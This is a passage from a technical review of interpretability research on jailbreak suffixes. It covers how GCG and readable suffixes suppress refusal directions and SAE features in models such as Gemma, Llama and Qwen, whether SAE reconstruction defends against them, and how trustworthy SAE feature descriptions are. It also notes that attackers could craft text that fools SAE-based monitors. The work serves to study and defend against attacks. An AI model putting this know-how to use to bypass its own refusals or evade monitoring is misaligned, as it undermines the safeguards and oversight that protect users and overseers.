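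Suffixes with higher dominance scores also worked on more instructions. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.62). The trend remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance only on attacks that the model had refused, so a high score isn't just a by-product of compliance. When they shrank the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to a tenth of their size, the attacks' success rate fell from 60% to 9% in Gemma 2 2B and from 60% to 24% in Llama 3.1 8B.

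A suffix may therefore weaken refusal just by reducing how much information about the harmful request reaches the template tokens, without containing anything opposed to refusal. The model can presumably still answer because the tokens of its reply can attend to the instruction directly.

The dominance score measures how much the suffix contributes but not which features that contribution contains, a question Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open. We also don't know why these suffixes attract so much attention. An attention score is a dot product between two vectors, so a suffix could raise it with one meaningful feature or with many small overlaps that add up.

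### Separate features for harm and refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs to look for the features behind the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they took the ten SAE features whose directions had the highest cosine similarity to the refusal direction. They then used gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the first token of the reply, often "I" in refusals such as "I cannot help", and kept the 20 features with the largest estimated effect.

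Multiplying these features' activations by −3 in Gemma and −1 in Llama made both models give harmful answers much more often. Features chosen by gradients alone were often irrelevant to refusal and worked much less well. Features chosen by cosine similarity alone worked in Llama but not in Gemma.

Yeo and colleagues then repeated the selection for seven kinds of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. Reversing these shared features produced more harmful answers than reversing the others, even when the others came from the same kind of request. The researchers therefore called the shared ones refusal features and the others harm features.

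Multiplying the harm features by −3 made the refusal features 48% less active in Gemma and 51% less active in Llama. Doing the same to 100 times as many random features reduced the refusal features' activity by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. This suggests that a word such as "bomb" activates harm features, which then help activate the refusal features.

The random set is a weaker control than its size suggests, because most features are inactive on any one prompt and stay at zero when multiplied by −3. It may therefore have changed the activations less than the harm features did. The test also gave features negative strengths, a problem Lee and Heimersheim noted in their own perturbations.

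To see what adversarial prompts change, Yeo and colleagues used harmful requests reworded to look harmless, about 70% of which worked on each model. GPT-4o rewrote these prompts in plainly harmful language, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the model refused the plain version. The table shows how much less active the features were on the adversarial version than on the plain one:

| Adversarial prompts | Features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
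|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | Refusal | 73% | 40% |
| Successful | Harm | 49% | 10% |
| Failed | Refusal | 18% | 10% |
| Failed | Harm | 30% | 5% |

Refusal features fell much further when the attack succeeded. In Llama, the harm features hardly changed, which fits the idea that a model can still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing. In Gemma, both groups fell, so the separation between harm and refusal is less clear there.

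GCG suffixes didn't work on either model, so Yeo and colleagues tested readable suffixes with words such as "fictional" or "satirical" instead. These reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, the refusal features fell sharply at the word "fictional", and reversing the harm features then had much less additional effect, which suggests that both may work through the same route. But people can already see why calling something fictional might make a model less likely to refuse, so we can't tell from these results whether gibberish suffixes also work through features whose connection to refusal people can understand.

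Yeo et al. used SAEs trained on the base models, which may miss features that chat training adds. He et al. trained their SAEs on chat models and also found features that steer a model towards refusal.

### Which changes predict that a suffix will transfer?

Many suffixes work on requests, and sometimes on models, that they weren't designed for. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for internal measurements that predict this. For each of four chat models, they produced 100 suffixes per request for 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model.

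Let h be the activation without the suffix, h′ the activation with it, and r the refusal direction. Two of their measurements split the change into parts:

- suffix push = r·h − r·h′, the movement away from refusal
- orthogonal shift = the length of the part of h′ − h that is perpendicular to r

They then used logistic regression to relate each measurement to success. A coefficient of c means that an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by eᶜ. The columns marked "together" come from an analysis that also included how strongly the plain request activated the refusal direction:

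| Model | Push, alone | Orthogonal shift, alone | Push, together | Orthogonal shift, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 2.59 | 1.44 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
| Vicuna 13B | 2.87 | 0.08 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.56 | 2.54 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Pushing one standard deviation harder against refusal would raise a 5% chance of success to about 41% in Qwen and about 16% in Llama 3.2. The orthogonal shift looks important in three of the models when analyzed alone, but most of its effect disappears once the analysis includes the push, and in two models its sign changes. Suffixes that move the activation far in other directions probably also tend to push harder against refusal.

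Attack success also depends on the request without the suffix. Requests that activated the refusal direction more strongly were harder to attack in three of the models, and in Vicuna this mattered more than the suffix's push. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained at most 5% of the variation in success. We would expect similarity to matter more if suffixes worked mainly by adding content related to one particular request.

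The push also helped to predict which suffixes would transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34, compared with 0.53 for the orthogonal shift. So few suffixes transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the analysis found no significant effects. In the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, attacks transferred when two networks had similar overlaps between features. Attacks may transfer between chat models for a simpler reason, which is that most of these models learn to refuse similar requests, so attacks have similar behaviour to suppress.

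### Is refusal one direction or a mixture?

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used an SAE to break down a refusal direction in Qwen3 1.7B. The refusals were admissions of ignorance, mostly starting with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei didn't test whether refusals of harmful requests use the same direction.

The dictionary directions most closely connected with refusal represented tone and register, including hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing, first-person wording, apology, and the opening word "As". Kazei tested the "As" direction on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. A large enough push along this single direction made a refusal opening the most likely first token for all 30.

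By itself, the opening-word direction can produce the same first word as the refusal direction used in the main steering tests. But the cosine between the two was only 0.25, so the opening-word direction accounts for about 6% of the refusal direction's squared length. By contrast, the apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but steering along it never made the model apologise. A feature can therefore be part of a direction without contributing to the effect the direction is named after.

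The effect was also narrower than full refusal. After a strong push along the main direction, nearly every reply to these questions opened like a refusal, but only about a third ended as one, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, gave about the same result.

Kazei's list of components is probably incomplete, because the SAE explained only half of the variation in the activations. But refusals of harmful requests also seem to involve a mix of directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, professional advice and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

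Yet adding any one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. One made it stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say briefly that it was confused. Using SAEs, Joad and colleagues found that all the directions shared a small core of features, while other features were specific to certain styles or topics. Directions rebuilt from their top refusal features had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. The 11 directions therefore look like different mixtures of many of the same features.

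How a model learns to refuse may affect how mixed the refusal direction is. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, which makes removing a single direction less effective. Much of a refusal vector may be unnecessary. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a vector for Llama 3.2 3B kept most of its effect on refusal after the researchers set all but 9 of its 3,072 entries to zero.

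The shared and specific SAE features that Joad and colleagues found are better evidence that refusal has several parts than finding two different directions that both control it. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes edits that control refusal while moving activations far from the usual direction. But the paper points out that unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default, so these edits don't prove that one direction is insufficient.

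A mixture of a few readable features is still interpretable and very different from hundreds of unrelated features that happen to overlap. But it makes "the suffix weakens refusal" a less precise description, because a suffix might suppress the usual opening words of a refusal, the recognition that a request is harmful, or both. The cosine similarity with the refusal direction would fall in each case.

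### How much of the change lies along refusal?

Arditi and colleagues and Ball and colleagues compared activations with a direction chosen because it controls refusal, and Yeo and colleagues considered only features close to that direction. A model that complies has stopped refusing, so it isn't surprising that these measurements fall when an attack succeeds. They didn't have to fall, though, because a suffix could have left the direction unchanged and interfered with later layers instead.

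To find out how much of the change involves refusal, we would need the share of the squared length of h′ − h that lies along the refusal direction. The regression coefficients don't give this share, because they measure each shift in standard deviations. Suppose a suffix moves the activation 5 units away from refusal and 20 units in perpendicular directions. The total change has a length of

√(5² + 20²) ≈ 20.6

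and only about 6% of its squared length lies along refusal. If the movement of 5 varied greatly between suffixes and the movement of 20 hardly varied, the smaller one could still predict success far better.

In a model with 2,048 dimensions, 6% would be about 120 times the share expected by chance. The suffix would then have a strong, specific effect on refusal, even though most of the change is something else. Much of the remainder might have nothing to do with the attack, since any added text changes the activations. Testing random suffixes of the same length would show how much of the remainder comes from adding text.

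Some of the remainder seems consistent. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that some suffixes that overcome refusal also give the model's replies a recognisable style. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that adversarial suffixes share more active SAE directions with one another than with random text.

We would learn little about how the suffix works by restoring the refusal direction to its original strength during an attack. The model would probably refuse again, but adding this direction makes it refuse even a harmless question about yoga. Restoring features in earlier layers, as suggested for the ostrich example, would be more informative, and a feature for fiction would be a natural place to start.

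Refusal may also be an unusually easy behavior to link to a single direction. Chat models learn to decline many kinds of request in similar words, which favors a compact representation of refusal. A prompt that makes a model say something false may have no comparable direction to act on. The gibberish prompts that imitate ordinary instructions target behaviors other than refusal, but the studies described earlier mainly examined the prompts' tokens and the outputs they produced.

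Kazei's results give some reason to expect a difference. Kazei searched all 32,768 dictionary directions and found only features for topics, phrasing and formatting, with none that marked confidently wrong answers in general. Pushing activations along a direction that predicted correct answers didn't reliably make answers right or wrong. The SAE covered only one layer and captured only half of the variation there, so the search could have missed such a feature.

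## Does an adversarial suffix still work when activations pass through a sparse autoencoder?

Suffixes designed for an ordinary chat model usually lose nearly all their effect when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at one layer. The suffixes may work through weak features, or through the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. But inserting an SAE also changes how a model answers prompts that have no suffix, and this disturbance could explain most of the results.

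### What the test can show

Researchers replace the activation h at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ, so later layers don't receive the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ. If a suffix works by strongly activating a few dictionary directions, it should still work, because ĥ includes those directions. Its effect should fade if it works through e or through many features too weak to pass the SAE's threshold.

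A suffix that still works when activations pass through an SAE could be working through interference. In the ostrich example, an SAE placed after the nudges had added up would keep the large false reading, so the SAE would have to be applied at an earlier layer to stop the attack.

A suffix's failure is also hard to interpret, because suffixes break easily. *SmoothLLM* (2023) reports that inserting 10% more characters into GCG suffixes, or changing a block of 10% of their characters, can cut their success rate below 1%. These edits change tokens rather than activations, but they disable the attack without targeting any feature. The test therefore needs at least two controls: the SAE's effect on requests without a suffix, and the effect of a random disturbance as large as the reconstruction error.

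### Suffixes for six models

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal ran the test on six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted one SAE into an intermediate layer of each model and used 218 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. GCG then searched for 20-token suffixes in 500 steps. It did this once for the plain model and once for the model with the SAE, where the gradients passed through the SAE. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer:

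| Model | Plain, no suffix | Plain, own suffix | With SAE, no suffix | With SAE, plain model's suffix | With SAE, own suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8% | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8% | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6% | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
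| Mistral 7B | 48.6% | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| Overall | 30.9% | 59.4% | 16.0% | 17.5% | 23.2% |

Saiyed and colleagues report that the SAE reduced the median success rate from 55.0% to 19.05%. According to one caption, both figures are for suffixes made for the plain models, but according to another, each version of a model was attacked with suffixes made for it. The second fits the table better, since the medians of the two "own suffix" columns, 53.2% and 20.0%, are close to the reported figures.

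Suffixes made for the plain models lost even more of their effect. They raised the overall success rate from 30.9% to 59.4% without the SAE, but only from 16.0% to 17.5% with it. We would expect this if the suffixes worked through weak features or the reconstruction error.

However, an attack can also work entirely through dictionary directions. When GCG searched through the SAE in Gemma 2 9B, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 38.1%, even though the later layers received only the SAE's reconstruction. On the model without the SAE, the same suffixes succeeded 31.2% of the time, hardly more than the 29.6% without a suffix, so they seem to exploit something specific to the combination of the model and its SAE. In the Llama and Mistral models, suffixes found by searching through the SAE did no better than no suffix.

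### How the SAE changes answers without a suffix

Inserting the SAE nearly halved the overall rate of harmful answers to requests with no suffix. The rate fell from 29.6% to 1.8% in Gemma 2 9B but rose from 18.8% to 26.1% in Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the apparent defence against suffixes must therefore come from a change unrelated to suffixes.

A model can give fewer harmful answers because it refuses more often or because its answers get worse. Saiyed and colleagues also tried 1,500 ready-made jailbreak prompts, and the results suggest that the answers got worse. A classifier judged 23.2% of the replies harmful without the SAE and 16.0% with it, although the confidence intervals overlap. But a search for phrases such as "I can't help" found no increase in refusals. These phrases appeared in about 4% of replies without the SAE and about 3% with it.

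It isn't surprising that an inserted SAE disturbs a chat model. The Gemma SAEs used here come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) and were trained on activations from models that had not yet had chat training, run on ordinary text. Lieberum and colleagues also found that reconstructing the residual stream harmed a model's predictions more than reconstructing the output of a single attention or MLP layer. They suggest this is because all later layers depend on the residual stream.

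*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* measures the problem in a much smaller model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. An SAE trained on web text explained 75% of the variation in the model's activations on conversations, so the typical error was about half as long as an activation's distance from the average. This SAE reproduced the refusal direction less accurately than an SAE trained on conversations. It took more than 32 of the web-text SAE's directions to approximate the refusal direction better than a single direction from the conversation SAE. Passing activations through an SAE trained on the wrong kind of text could therefore change whether a model refuses, with or without a suffix.

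### Sparser SAEs and earlier layers

Saiyed and colleagues varied the SAE's L0 in Gemma 2 9B and tested suffixes made for the model without an SAE. The suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time at an L0 of 11, 3.2% at 36, 14.4% at 68, 15.6% at 138 and 21.2% at 310, compared with 77.3% without an SAE. They describe this as a dose–response relationship: stronger compression (lower L0) removes more of what makes the suffix work.

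An SAE with a higher L0 keeps more of the weakly active directions, so the trend fits the idea that suffixes depend on them. But a higher L0 normally also makes the reconstruction more accurate, so the model behaves more like the plain one. This would explain why suffixes optimised through the SAE also worked better on the plain model at higher L0. Their success rate there rose from 26.0% at an L0 of 11 to 43.8% at an L0 of 310. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know, at each L0, how often the model answered without a suffix and how well it did ordinary tasks.

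The layer mattered too. In Gemma 2 9B, the plain model's suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE in layer 5 and 51.4% with one in layer 35. The table gives the results for two other models:

| Model | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 | Layer 15 | Layer 19 | Layer 23 | Layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.6% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 16.2% | 32.4% | 59.6% | 53.7% |

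Suffixes succeeded on plain Qwen 58.8% of the time, so an SAE in layer 23 didn't weaken them. By layer 23 the suffix may already have changed the model's decision to refuse, and an SAE that reconstructs this decision accurately will preserve it, however the suffix caused it. Most GCG attacks seem to need attention to carry information from the suffix to the template tokens, and an SAE in an early layer can change the suffix's activations before this happens. Results from early layers are therefore more relevant to how a suffix works, but any reconstruction error there also has more layers in which to do damage.

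The result also depends on which SAE the researchers insert. The Llama figures in this table come from a different set of SAEs than the main experiment's. At layer 19 of the same model, suffixes made for the plain model succeeded 22.5% of the time with one SAE and 0.5% with the other. The plain model's rate with no suffix was 18.8%, so the second SAE probably did more than remove the effect of the suffix.

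### Do the suffixes activate the same directions?

Saiyed and colleagues also compared the dictionary directions that different suffixes activated most strongly. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.36 between two adversarial suffixes and 0.09 between an adversarial suffix and random text. If each text had 100 directions, two suffixes would share about 53 of them, and a suffix and random text would share about 17. They conclude that attacks converge on a shared set of features, and that this explains why suffixes transfer between models.

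The comparison is meaningful only if the suffixes go through the same SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Saiyed and colleagues' appendix gives the similarities separately for each SAE, and their published code extracts features with one SAE at a time, so they seem to have used the same SAE within each comparison. Even so, the similarities show only that one model responds similarly to suffixes designed for different models, not that those models represent the suffixes in the same way.

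The random text is a weak control because it differs from GCG suffixes in many ways unrelated to the attack. It consists of random strings of letters, numbers or other characters, while GCG suffixes contain whole words and pieces of code. The random strings also resembled one another almost as much as the adversarial suffixes did, with average similarities of 0.33 and 0.36 in the appendix. The adversarial suffixes were clearly more alike than the random strings only in Llama, where the similarity was 0.37 for GCG, 0.46 for another attack and 0.28 for the random strings.

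Better controls would be suffixes that GCG optimised for a harmless purpose, or unsuccessful suffixes from the same search. Even with these controls, a shared direction might not contribute to the attack. *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that tiny changes to a text can alter its SAE features while hardly affecting the model's output.

There was also little transfer between plain models to explain. A typical suffix from one succeeded on another only 8.75% of the time, whereas even the most resistant plain model gave harmful answers to 13.8% of the requests with no suffix.

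### Missing features or a harder search?

Saiyed and colleagues recorded the gradients that guided GCG's search in Llama 3.1 8B. With the SAE, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from 0.50 to 0.80. The attack loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the reply the attacker wants, rose from 0.82 to 1.08. The changes in Gemma 2 9B were similar, with cosine similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.76 and attack loss from 0.38 to 0.61.

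They interpret these results as a "representational bottleneck", in which the SAE leaves the attacker fewer useful directions. They also report more concentrated gradients in Llama, but the change was very small. The strongest direction's share of the gradients' variation rose from 98.3% without the SAE to 98.6% with it. In Gemma, it was 97.5% in both cases.

The SAE could raise the attack loss without acting as a bottleneck, because it makes most text harder for the model to predict. In the small Qwen model, the SAE trained on web text raised the loss on ordinary conversations by 0.50, about twice the increase in attack loss here. The gradients could be more repetitive because the search was stuck. If GCG finds few useful swaps, the suffix changes little from one step to the next, so its gradient does too.

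A longer search on 50 requests suggests that 500 steps were too few. When Saiyed and colleagues used 1,500, suffixes optimised through Llama's SAE succeeded 64% of the time on the plain model, up from 24%. Suffixes made for plain Llama still succeeded 34% of the time with the SAE, and the equivalent rate in Gemma fell from 10% to 4%. Saiyed and colleagues conclude that longer optimisation doesn't easily overcome the defence, but they don't report the most relevant test, in which suffixes optimised through the SAE for 1,500 steps are used against the same model with the SAE in place. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that defended models often required longer suffixes, more steps or a handwritten starting string, but GCG could still succeed.

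Saiyed and colleagues also tried BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without using gradients. The SAE reduced its median success rate from 19.35% to 9.7%, so obstructed gradients can't be the only reason for the lower rates. But BEAST was ineffective in this experiment. Without the SAE, its suffixes succeeded 20.4% of the time overall, less often than the requests did with no suffix. Its lower success rate with the SAE may only reflect the general fall in harmful answers.

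### Why did the image attack survive?

The attacks on CLIP that Stevinson and colleagues tested almost always survived reconstruction. The CLIP and language-model experiments measured success differently, so comparing them doesn't show that image attacks use strong dictionary directions and suffixes don't. With CLIP, an attack counted as defeated only if reconstruction restored the correct label out of 1,000. With the language models, any reply that wasn't harmful, even nonsense, counted as a failed attack. A reconstruction that only scrambled the activation would therefore leave most of the image attacks successful and make most of the suffixes fail.

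*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examined defences that try to clean an attacked image before a network classifies it. These defences mostly smoothed or redirected the perturbation and seldom restored the network's original response.

The CLIP SAEs may also have been more accurate. In the collection they came from, described in *Prisma* (2025), one set of SAEs for the CLS token explained 96% of the variation in layer 2 and 84% in layer 11. Reconstruction restored the largest number of correct labels in layer 11, where these SAEs are least accurate. In earlier layers, the attack may also have bypassed the SAE through the image patches.

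CLIP also gives its answer in one pass, whereas a language model writes its reply token by token, and an SAE left in place disturbs the model at each one. An image attacker has much finer control over the input and can push the network well past the point where its answer changes. A suffix of 20 tokens may only just succeed, in which case a small disturbance would stop it.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

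Researchers can avoid much of this disturbance by changing selected dictionary directions and adding the reconstruction error back. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues did this with four chat models. They compared the activations on the words of a harmful request when it appeared alone and when it was inside a jailbreak prompt. They selected the directions along which the activations shifted consistently, and subtracted the average shift along those directions whenever the model ran. Because they added the error back, this was equivalent to adding one fixed vector to every activation.

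The method made the models safer against 13 kinds of jailbreak, including some it hadn't learned from. It also preserved the models' other abilities better than a similar vector calculated without an SAE. Effective protection often required tens to hundreds of directions. These results are better evidence that dictionary directions contribute to an attack, because the method leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. But the jailbreaks were readable prompts, such as role-play instructions and persuasive rewordings, rather than GCG suffixes.

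The fixed vector might also work by making the model more cautious in general, without reversing what the jailbreak did. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened a single refusal direction in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini while keeping the reconstruction error. Refusals of unsafe prompts on one test rose from 58% to 96%. But refusals of safe prompts rose from 6% to 68%, and accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 69% to 36%, even though the model didn't refuse any of that test's questions.

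A more direct test for a gibberish suffix would start from the plain request and change the activations only at the template tokens before the reply. Researchers could add the part of the suffix's effect that the SAE reconstructs, Δĥ, in one run and the remainder, Δe, in another. If Δĥ alone made the model comply and Δe alone didn't, the suffix would be working through dictionary directions at that layer. Random changes of the same size would show how much of either effect came from disturbing the activations in any direction.

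## How far can an SAE's description of a perturbation be trusted?

An SAE can suggest which features a perturbation changes, but researchers need to test those suggestions on the model itself. The list of features depends on which SAE they use and how they apply it, and sparse training can make one change look like several. The most useful test is to undo only the listed changes and check whether the model gives its original answer again.

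### Two ways to describe a change

Suppose a network's activation is h on the original input and h′ on the perturbed one. A researcher could pass the difference, Δh = h′ − h, through the SAE's encoder and see which directions become active, or encode h′ and h separately and subtract the second set of values from the first. These two methods can give completely different answers.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explain why encoding the difference is misleading. A small invented example shows the problem. An SAE has two perpendicular directions, "French" and "cooking". Every activation in this model contains a constant −4 along the French direction, whatever the text, so the encoder adds 4 to compensate:

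French = ReLU(x₁ + 4)

cooking = ReLU(x₂)

An English recipe has the activation (−4, 3), and a perturbation moves it to (−3, 1), so Δh is (1, −2).

| What we encode | French | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 0 | 3 |
| Perturbed activation | 1 | 1 |
| Perturbed values minus original values | +1 | −2 |
| Δh | 5 | 0 |
| A vector of zeros | 4 | 0 |

Encoding the two activations separately gives the right answer. Encoding Δh greatly exaggerates French and misses the larger change, the fall in cooking. Subtracting the activations removed the constant −4, but the encoder still adds 4 to cancel it, so even a vector of zeros seems to contain French. The ReLU sets the negative value for cooking to zero. Making Δh longer doesn't help, since tripling it gives 7 for French and 0 for cooking.

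Encoding Δh can also activate features that neither text contains. Suppose the SAE has a third direction, "travel", with a cosine of −0.8 with cooking and 0 with French. It is inactive on both texts, but its reading on Δh is −2 × −0.8 = 1.6.

Mayne and colleagues found all these problems in Gemma 2 2B. They averaged the differences between 340 pairs of prompts to get a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. The most active SAE direction had a value of 95.0 on this vector and 89.1 on a vector of zeros, and the two vectors shared four of their five most active directions. Of the directions active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the subtracted prompts, so a correct description needs many negative values. One direction that rarely activated on any of the prompts appeared in the description only because it had a cosine similarity of −0.82 with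 a direction that the vector suppressed.

Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the activations separately but didn't test this. Conmy and Nanda had tried it earlier in 2024 with GPT-2 XL, using the sentence "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation. A steering vector built from the ten most active features of the first sentence worked far better when they also subtracted three to five features of the second. But at medium strengths, the full difference between the two SAE reconstructions still steered the model noticeably less well than the original vector.

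Part of the change is lost because the SAE makes an error on each activation. With f and f′ for the original and perturbed values, the full change is

Δh = Σ (f′ᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ + Δe

where Δe is the difference between the two reconstruction errors. If an SAE explains 80% of the variation in a model's activations, the typical error is about 45% as long as an activation's distance from the average. Two unrelated errors of this size would differ by about 63% of that distance, which could be more than the whole perturbation. Errors on similar activations should partly cancel, because much of the error is predictable from the activation, but researchers need to measure how much remains.

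The SAE's threshold can also distort the measured changes, because the SAE sets activations below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, a feature that rises from 0.4 to 0.6 seems to rise by 0.6, and one that rises from 0.1 to 0.4 seems not to change. In the ostrich example, most of the 500 small changes could disappear from the list. A short list is therefore weak evidence that the perturbation changed only a few features.

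### Fitting the difference directly

Another option is to keep the SAE's dictionary, discard its encoder, and fit Δh as a weighted sum of a few dictionary directions, with negative weights allowed. A standard method, matching pursuit, finds the direction with the largest dot product with Δh, ignoring the sign, and subtracts the part of Δh along that direction. It then repeats this on the remainder. In the example above, it first finds cooking at −2 and then French at +1, which leaves no remainder.

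*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) selects directions in this way, although its dictionary consists of real activations. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds matching pursuit into the SAE itself and proves that the unexplained part shrinks with every step. Researchers can therefore plot the share of Δh explained against the number of directions used. They should check that their code keeps the sign of each value. The pseudocode that Lewis Smith published alongside Conmy and Nanda's experiment drops the signs, which would give the wrong result for a feature whose activation falls.

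A method can fit the data well and still find the wrong features. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Matching pursuit reconstructed the data well but scored poorly at identifying the features, because it used overlaps between them to improve the fit. Smith compared a related method with an SAE's own encoder on one interpretable feature. The two agreed closely when the feature was strongly active, but their values were barely correlated when it was weakly active. An attack that works through interference would consist mostly of weak changes, where the choice of method matters most.

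The effect on the model can also guide the fit. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, studied vectors that make a model perform a task such as giving a word's opposite. Encoding these vectors directly activated more than ten SAE directions on average, most of them irrelevant. A sparse fit with 5 or 20 directions also lost too much of the effect. They then adjusted the SAE values to minimise

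loss on the task + λ Σ |θᵢ|

where θᵢ is the value of direction i. This removed 50–80% of the active directions and preserved the vectors' effect.

The same method could find a short combination of features that produces the same wrong answer as an attack. But it might not be the combination that the attack used, since the search can settle on any combination that works. Some of Kharlapenko and colleagues' simplified vectors worked better than the originals. Similarly, a single "anger" feature that Conmy and Nanda found in a vector for steering GPT-2 XL worked better than the full vector.

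### Small changes to the text can change the list

Even when researchers encode each activation separately, a small edit can change the active features a great deal. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (earlier titled *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*), Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured this in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used harmful and harmless requests, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art or science, mostly 5 to 30 tokens long. Each attack could replace or add only one token.

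In Gemma 2 9B, the attacks reduced the overlap between the most active features before and after the change to roughly 20–30%. Attacks designed to imitate an unrelated text nearly doubled the overlap with that text's features. Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual features on or off, and succeeded with more than 60% of the selected features overall and about 90% when switching them off. They consistently failed to activate the features with the lowest values, probably because many of these never activate on any text.

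To check whether the model itself had changed, they trained simple classifiers on its activations to detect one broad property of each dataset, such as whether a request was harmful. After the attacks, the share of texts in which these classifiers missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. The model's short summaries of the texts also rarely mentioned the added token.

This is weaker evidence than an unchanged output would be, because Li and colleagues didn't compare the model's next-token probabilities. A classifier can still detect a harmful request when many other features have changed. Some of the new SAE readings may therefore reflect real changes in the model.

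Their experiment with synonyms is more useful for interpreting ordinary attacks, because nobody designed the synonyms to mislead an SAE. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66–73% in the most active features. If an attack on a text of similar length changes 30% of these features, it has changed no more than a synonym would. The synonyms did not switch any of the individually selected features on or off, so a change in a strongly active feature is better evidence than a change in the whole list.

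An SAE's description is harder to trust when the SAE is used to monitor a model, because an attacker could search for text that both changes the model's behaviour and produces a list of features that looks harmless.

### One change can look like several

Sparse training encourages an SAE to use few directions, even when more would give a clearer description. Suppose a model has separate features for "animal" and "dog", and "dog" is never active without "animal". The SAE can represent a dog with one active direction instead of two by learning a "dog" direction that includes "animal" and leaving its "animal" direction inactive whenever a dog is present. Researchers call this absorption.

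Now suppose a perturbation adds "dog" to a text that is already about animals. The SAE values change from

animal = 1, dog = 0

to

animal = 0, dog = 1

In the SAE's description, the perturbation appears to have removed "animal" and added "dog", though the model's "animal" feature didn't change. The reconstruction is still perfect, so the reconstruction error wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Shi and colleagues describe a case that David Chanin and others found in Gemma 2 2B. A direction for words beginning with "s" was inactive on the word "short", and a direction specific to that word was active instead. Removing the specific direction lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to other letters, while removing any other direction changed it by less than 0.5. Average rates of this kind of replacement, called absorption, reached about 35% in some SAEs, although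 the tests covered only the first letters of words.

An SAE can also split one feature into many. In GPT-2 small, information about the order of two names in a sentence was spread over at least ten directions, each active on a different small set of prompts. Training can favour splitting even when the data has no finer structure. On artificial data made of two clusters, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 directions had a better training score than the best dictionary of two directions. An SAE can also need many directions to describe a feature that follows a curve, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

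Feature splitting is a serious problem here because one meaningful feature split into 50 pieces could look much like interference. Researchers should repeat the measurement with dictionaries of several sizes and group directions that have similar effects before counting them.

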